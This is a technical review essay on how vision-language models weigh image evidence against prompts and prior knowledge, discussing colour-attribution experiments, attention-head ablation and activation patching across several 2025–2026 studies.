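*Pixels Versus Priors* found that models often answer from the image even when the question asks for general knowledge. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) found models answering from prior knowledge on a question about the image. Rudman and Golovanevsky supervised this second study, which examines only the models' answers, not their internal activations.

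Nemitz and colleagues found black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects named in Visual CounterFact. They coloured between 0% and 100% of each drawing in small patches, using either the object's usual colour or a wrong one, and did the same with simple shapes that have no usual colour. The dataset, Graded Color Attribution, has about 20,000 images. The question was always "What color is the [object] in the image?" They tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and compared them with 173 people.

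When a drawing had no colour, four of the five models named the object's usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. When 20% of a drawing was in the object's usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time. On shapes without a usual colour, the models' answers were close to people's.

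The comparison is not quite even, because people chose between three buttons, one of them "white", while the models apparently received only the question. The button may have reminded people that white was a possible answer. That difference would not explain why the models did so much better on shapes than on objects, and this gap is the stronger evidence for an effect of the prior.

The researchers also asked the models to state a rule for what percentage of an object must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. An answer follows the rule if it names the colour at or above that percentage and "white" below it. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour priors. This is probably its rate at the worst levels of colouring rather than its average, because the results section says its rule-following "drops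 as low as 40%". All the models followed their rules most closely when a drawing was almost uncoloured or almost fully coloured.

When Nemitz and colleagues asked the models directly for the percentage of colour, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates close to the truth, so misjudging the amount of colour does not fully explain GPT-5-mini's errors. The other three models tended to overestimate, which may account for some of their violations. The object drawings also contained more dark and grey lines than the shapes did. After the researchers corrected for this, the models still followed their rules less often on objects in their usual colour than on shapes, by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the others. For people, the difference was about two points in the other direction and could have been due to chance.

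The paper's subtitle, "Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't", overstates these results. People who stated their rule before seeing the drawings said on average that 60% of an object must have the colour, but they switched at about 33%. Around the middle of the range, only about 30% of their answers followed their stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. But the earlier research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, less than the gap of 27 points here. People's consistency rises above 80% only when the researchers judge them by the percentage at which they actually switched, a more lenient standard than the one for the models. The study better supports a narrower claim, that knowing an object's usual colour affects the models' judgements much more than people's.

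These findings are compatible with the blue strawberry results because the two tasks differ in how much colour the picture contains. Visual CounterFact recolours the whole object, which gives the model strong evidence against its prior, whereas an uncoloured drawing gives it almost none. Outline drawings usually omit colour, so a model that answers "red" may be describing the strawberry the drawing represents. When more than 55% of a drawing was coloured, the models named that colour nearly every time, even when it was wrong for the object.

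## Removing attention heads to test what they do

Steering does not show which attention heads determine whether the model follows the image or the prior when they conflict. Patching can find candidate heads, and ablation removes them to test whether the model needs them.

### What replaces the missing head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 5 but is 6 for a blue strawberry. Mean ablation removes only the 1 specific to this input, while zero ablation removes all 6. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's whole output, including its average.

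Zero ablation is cruder than mean ablation because it also removes the part of a head's output that stays the same across inputs, which later layers may depend on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task can still lower performance by pushing later components outside their normal range.

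Researchers need a control when they remove attention heads, usually the removal of an equal number of random heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses 1,000 random draws, some matched by layer, and measures the effect on examples not used to choose the heads. It also describes the easy programming mistake of zeroing part of the attention output after the model has mixed the heads together. On a copying task, the correct and incorrect versions gave almost unrelated results, and their top five heads did not overlap.

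### When the prompt misstates the picture

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt gives the wrong number of objects. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro to count the objects in pictures from the CountBench dataset and, for each model, kept the pictures it counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe the objects in those pictures, using prompts that overstated the count by one to five, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

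With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, that rate approached 80% to 90% and the size of the error mattered much less, with models even describing 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The researchers suspect that models are more likely to follow the prompt when they are less confident in the count. Confidence fell when there were more than four objects, but its correlation with prompt-following across individual examples was moderate in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) and weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1).

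To find the heads responsible for the errors, they ablated each head in turn and ranked them by how often the answer changed from the false number to the true one. Removing L0.H3 alone corrected 49% of LLaVA-OneVision's errors and 39% of Qwen2-VL's. They then removed the top one, three, five or ten heads and kept the number that worked best for each model. Removing ten heads badly damaged Qwen2-VL, and the success rate fell from 67% with three heads removed to 3% with ten.

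| Model | Heads removed | False number: before | False number: random heads removed | False number: chosen heads removed | True number: before | True number: chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, so general damage to those layers cannot explain the result. But some avoided errors did not become correct answers, and the share of answers with neither number rose from 5–12% to 19–26%.

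Rudman and colleagues used an unusual form of mean ablation, in which they averaged a head's output over all the tokens of the current input and put that average at every token. The average still depends on the image and the prompt, so the procedure mainly erases the differences between tokens. The experiment shows that following the prompt requires these heads to produce different outputs for different tokens.

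The ablation had small side effects. Accuracy on the plain counting question rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point in the others. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and MM-Vet, a broader test, no score changed by more than two points. But when the prompt gave the right number, the ablation lowered the probability of that number written as a word by 18% in LLaVA-OneVision, which rarely answers in digits. This does not necessarily change the answer, but the ablation may do some harm when the prompt is correct.

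The researchers also tested the heads identified in the counting task on colour, using pictures from Visual CounterFact and prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" for a yellow banana. Removing these heads cut agreement with the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement comes from answers that name no colour (10% to 16% of all answers). The colour test lacks a random-head comparison, but it uses a task that played no part in choosing the heads, so the counting result is unlikely to be an accident of selection.

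LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model, Qwen2, with different image encoders. The same two heads rank highest in both models, and five of their top ten heads are the same. Two random sets of ten from 784 heads would share 0.13 heads on average. The overlap is good evidence that the heads acquired their role in the language model before anyone connected it to an image encoder. A natural next test would be to give Qwen2 the same false prompt with a text description of three waterlilies.

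Many of the heads are in layer 0, and the researchers conclude that they copy information from the prompt. The format of the answers supports this, since the prompts gave the number as a digit and Janus-Pro answered in digits 44% of the time before the ablation but only 3% afterwards. However, the models could still repeat a sentence on request in 96% to 100% of cases, so these are not general copying heads. Removing a head in layer 0 also changes the input to every later layer, so the models may instead have stopped linking "4" to "waterlilies", which would leave the picture as their only source for the number. Asking the ablated models what number the prompt mentioned would help distinguish the two explanations.

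### Removing the heads behind knowledge answers

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues studied conflicts between an image and the model's prior. They tested five models: Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion parameters), LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) and PaliGemma (3 and 10 billion). They gave each model a recoloured picture with a visual question ("What color is this strawberry here?") and a knowledge question ("What color is a strawberry usually?").

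The researchers patched activations at the last token from the knowledge run into the visual run, and vice versa. The restoration score is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes. For example, if the two competing answers were red and blue, the score difference would be the logit for red minus the logit for blue.

| Run | Red minus blue | Restoration score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
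| Visual question | −4 | | Blue |
| Knowledge question | 2 | | Red |
| Visual question, head patched from the knowledge run | −1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | Blue |
| Knowledge question, head patched from the visual run | −1 | −3/−6 = 0.5 | Blue |

The head closes half the gap in both directions, but only the knowledge answer flips, because red started with the smaller lead. So a difference in flip rates can come from the starting margins rather than the head. This matters because much of the paper's evidence consists of flip rates. The margins probably don't explain the whole difference, though, since the restoration scores for the residual stream also rose earlier and more strongly towards the visual answer.

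To select heads, Lietzow and colleagues plotted each head's two average scores against each other and found the line along which the heads varied most. Heads more than two standard deviations along this line in the positive direction count as "promoting", and those equally far in the negative direction as "suppressing". The two groups make up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. The cut-off largely guarantees such a small share, since about 4.6% of heads would fall outside it under a normal distribution, but the researchers present the share as evidence that the mechanism is sparse.

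Removing attention heads gives better evidence that a few of them matter. The researchers zeroed all the promoting heads at the last token and counted how often the answer changed to the competing colour.

| Model | Examples kept | Heads removed | Knowledge answers flipped | Visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
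| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

They conclude that the image supplies the default answer and that these heads override it with the prior. Removing the heads as a group was important in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where 85.5% of the examples flipped by removing the whole group did not flip when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, however, removing a single head, L15.H7, flipped 58.7% of knowledge answers.

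Unlike the study of false prompts, this one reports no random-head control. The suppressing heads partly serve as one, since removing them flipped only 0.5% to 19.2% of knowledge answers, but there were fewer of them in every model. Counting only changes to the competing colour also helps rule out general damage, because a model broken by zero ablation would not reliably name the colour in the picture. However, this rule could hide some damage to visual answers, since a change from blue to green would not count.

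Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads into writing heads and routing heads. Writing heads, in the late layers, directly raise the score of an answer. To find them, the researchers took the difference between a head's outputs for the two questions and applied the logit lens. For a few heads in each model, the colour in the picture was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the other heads affected the answer but almost never showed this pattern. The researchers call those in earlier layers routing heads because they seem to control which information moves forward.

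The evidence for routing is clearest in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, where the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the visual question than for the knowledge question. In PaliGemma their attention to the image hardly changed, so "routing" there mostly means that a head matters without writing the answer. The two roles may also overlap. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks "pointer" and "writer" heads in four newer VLMs, and 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads appear on both lists.

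MLPs had less influence than attention heads in most models. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where removing three MLP layers flipped 74.0% of knowledge answers, not far below the 84.9% from removing attention heads.

### What the selected heads respond to

The researchers kept only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467. Some selection is unavoidable, as it was for NOTICE, but this rule excludes the failures that motivated the work. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, answered only 17.7% of the knowledge questions about recoloured pictures correctly. The results identify heads that the model needs when it answers correctly, but they don't show whether those heads are inactive or just too weak when it fails.

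A more serious problem is that the two runs differ only in the wording of the question. A head could be selected because it signals that the user asked what is usual, not because it carries knowledge about strawberries. If removing it made the model treat "usually" as "here", answers to the knowledge question would change to blue and answers to the visual question would stay blue, which is the pattern in the table. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. They suggest asking both questions about both the normal and the recoloured picture, to see whether the heads have an extra effect when the image contradicts the model's knowledge.

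They also repeated the study on WHOOPS!, a set of odd scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand. Only 17 to 33 examples per model met their criteria. The new search found most of the same promoting heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the heads selected on WHOOPS! flipped 38% to 59% of knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, a significant difference in every model except LLaVA-NeXT. So the heads are not specific to colour. But the questions again differed in wording ("generally" and "here"), so both searches would also find heads that respond to the wording.

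Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions and asked models about either the picture or the caption. In Qwen2.5-VL they found a "router head", L11.H14, that favours whichever source the question asks about. Multiplying its output by ten raised accuracy on Pascal VOC pictures from 91.7% to 95.2% for questions about the image and from 86.0% to 92.3% for questions about the caption. They also found "promotion heads", which favour one source regardless of the question. None of the three heads they single out is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues selected in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the two kinds of conflict may depend on different heads, or the two searches may detect different things.

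*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoided the wording problem by using a single prompt. The researchers showed the model a picture of a wolf howling at the sun and had it complete "The wolf is howling at the". With the logit lens, they picked 20 heads that favoured the usual answer ("moon") and 20 that favoured the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, strengthening the first group's attention to text and weakening the second group's attention to the image raised the share of usual answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%, while the same interventions on 100 random heads had little effect. This is better evidence that certain heads influence the conflict itself. But the researchers adjusted both groups at once, so the result cannot show whether the picture's answer is the default.

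Lietzow and colleagues ran their own check, keeping the question fixed and varying the picture. When they removed the promoting heads selected this way, the results were quite different.

| Model | Knowledge answers flipped | Visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

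They argue that visual answers are still more robust, since 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% of knowledge answers in the main experiment. That is true, but the asymmetry reversed in three of the five models. Visual answers, too, depend on particular heads, which a search that varies only the question is badly suited to finding. The first three rows partly make up for the missing random-head control, because they show that removing other influential heads does not always disturb knowledge answers.

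In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the 50 heads that contribute most to vision made a model's captions rely heavily on generic language priors. A model's apparent default behavior therefore depends partly on which heads researchers remove.

### Why last-token patching can fail

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, also used Visual CounterFact, but found that patching the last token flipped only 0% to 1% of answers. They asked about the colour in the picture and copied activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Patching every token at the chosen layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. In most of the nine models, patching only the image tokens worked almost as well, while patching only the text tokens had almost no effect.

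The two studies' results can be reconciled. As in BLIP, attention heads in later layers can undo a patch made in an earlier layer. Here, they can do so by reading the color blue from the unpatched image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture in both runs, so no information from a different picture could counteract their patch.

The choice of layer also matters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested one layer per model, chosen based on where the logit lens first showed the picture's colour clearly ahead. In LLaVA-NeXT that was around layer 13 of 32. In the other study, last-token patches towards the usual colour flipped half of LLaVA-NeXT's answers only at layer 31, so they would probably have done little at layer 13 either. The failure at one middle layer shows that last-token interventions can miss much of the visual mechanism, which may be one reason visual answers look so robust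 in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. It does not show that last-token patching is useless in VLMs.

### Two apparent contradictions

Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded from their logit lens study that models use the prior first and the image later. But Lietzow and colleagues concluded that visual information comes first, because patches towards the picture's colour reached a 50% flip rate 3 to 19 layers before patches towards the usual colour.

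The logit lens shows which colour a vector would favour if the model stopped at that layer, while patching shows what the vector leads to after all the remaining layers have run. A vector at layer 12 could carry the instruction to use the picture without yet favouring blue, and later layers could then fetch the colour. An early effect of patching therefore does not show that the colour itself has reached the last token. Smaller margins on knowledge questions would also make patches towards the picture look effective at an earlier layer.

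The two studies also used different examples. The logit lens study included knowledge questions that models answered incorrectly with "blue", where a late change from red to blue would appear, but the later study excluded them. The studies shared only some models, and the late change was common only in LLaVA-NeXT.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested the timing more directly by training simple classifiers to read the picture's colour from the models' activations. The classifiers already worked well a tenth of the way through the network, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. So the picture's colour is available early, even while the prior ranks higher in the logit lens.

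False prompts override images, while images override the knowledge stored in models' weights. These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of "text". "Describe the 4 waterlilies" puts a false claim in the input, whereas the usual colour of strawberries is stored in the weights. A model could produce both results by relying most on the prompt, less on the image and least on its stored knowledge.

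Other research supports the first part of that order. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked models about plausible objects missing from a picture. On one set of pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly said the object was absent 81.5% of the time when asked directly, but when the question assumed the object was there, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", it rejected that assumption only 64.8% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 54.6% and 6.3%.

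But the order is not fixed. LLaVA-OneVision almost always accepted a false colour in the prompt, yet Hua and colleagues found that it favoured the image over a false caption. Their question asks the model to distinguish the caption from the image, whereas "the purple banana" is part of the user's request, which a cooperative model may accept. The strength of the visual evidence also matters. Models followed false prompts more when there were more objects to count, and they named the usual colour of the objects in some colourless drawings.

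The lists of heads cannot yet show whether one mechanism handles both conflicts. The heads behind false-prompt errors are mostly in early and middle layers, and those behind knowledge answers are mostly in the second half of the network. However, Rudman and colleagues ablated heads at every token, while Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last token and so could not detect an early head that acts on the words of the question.
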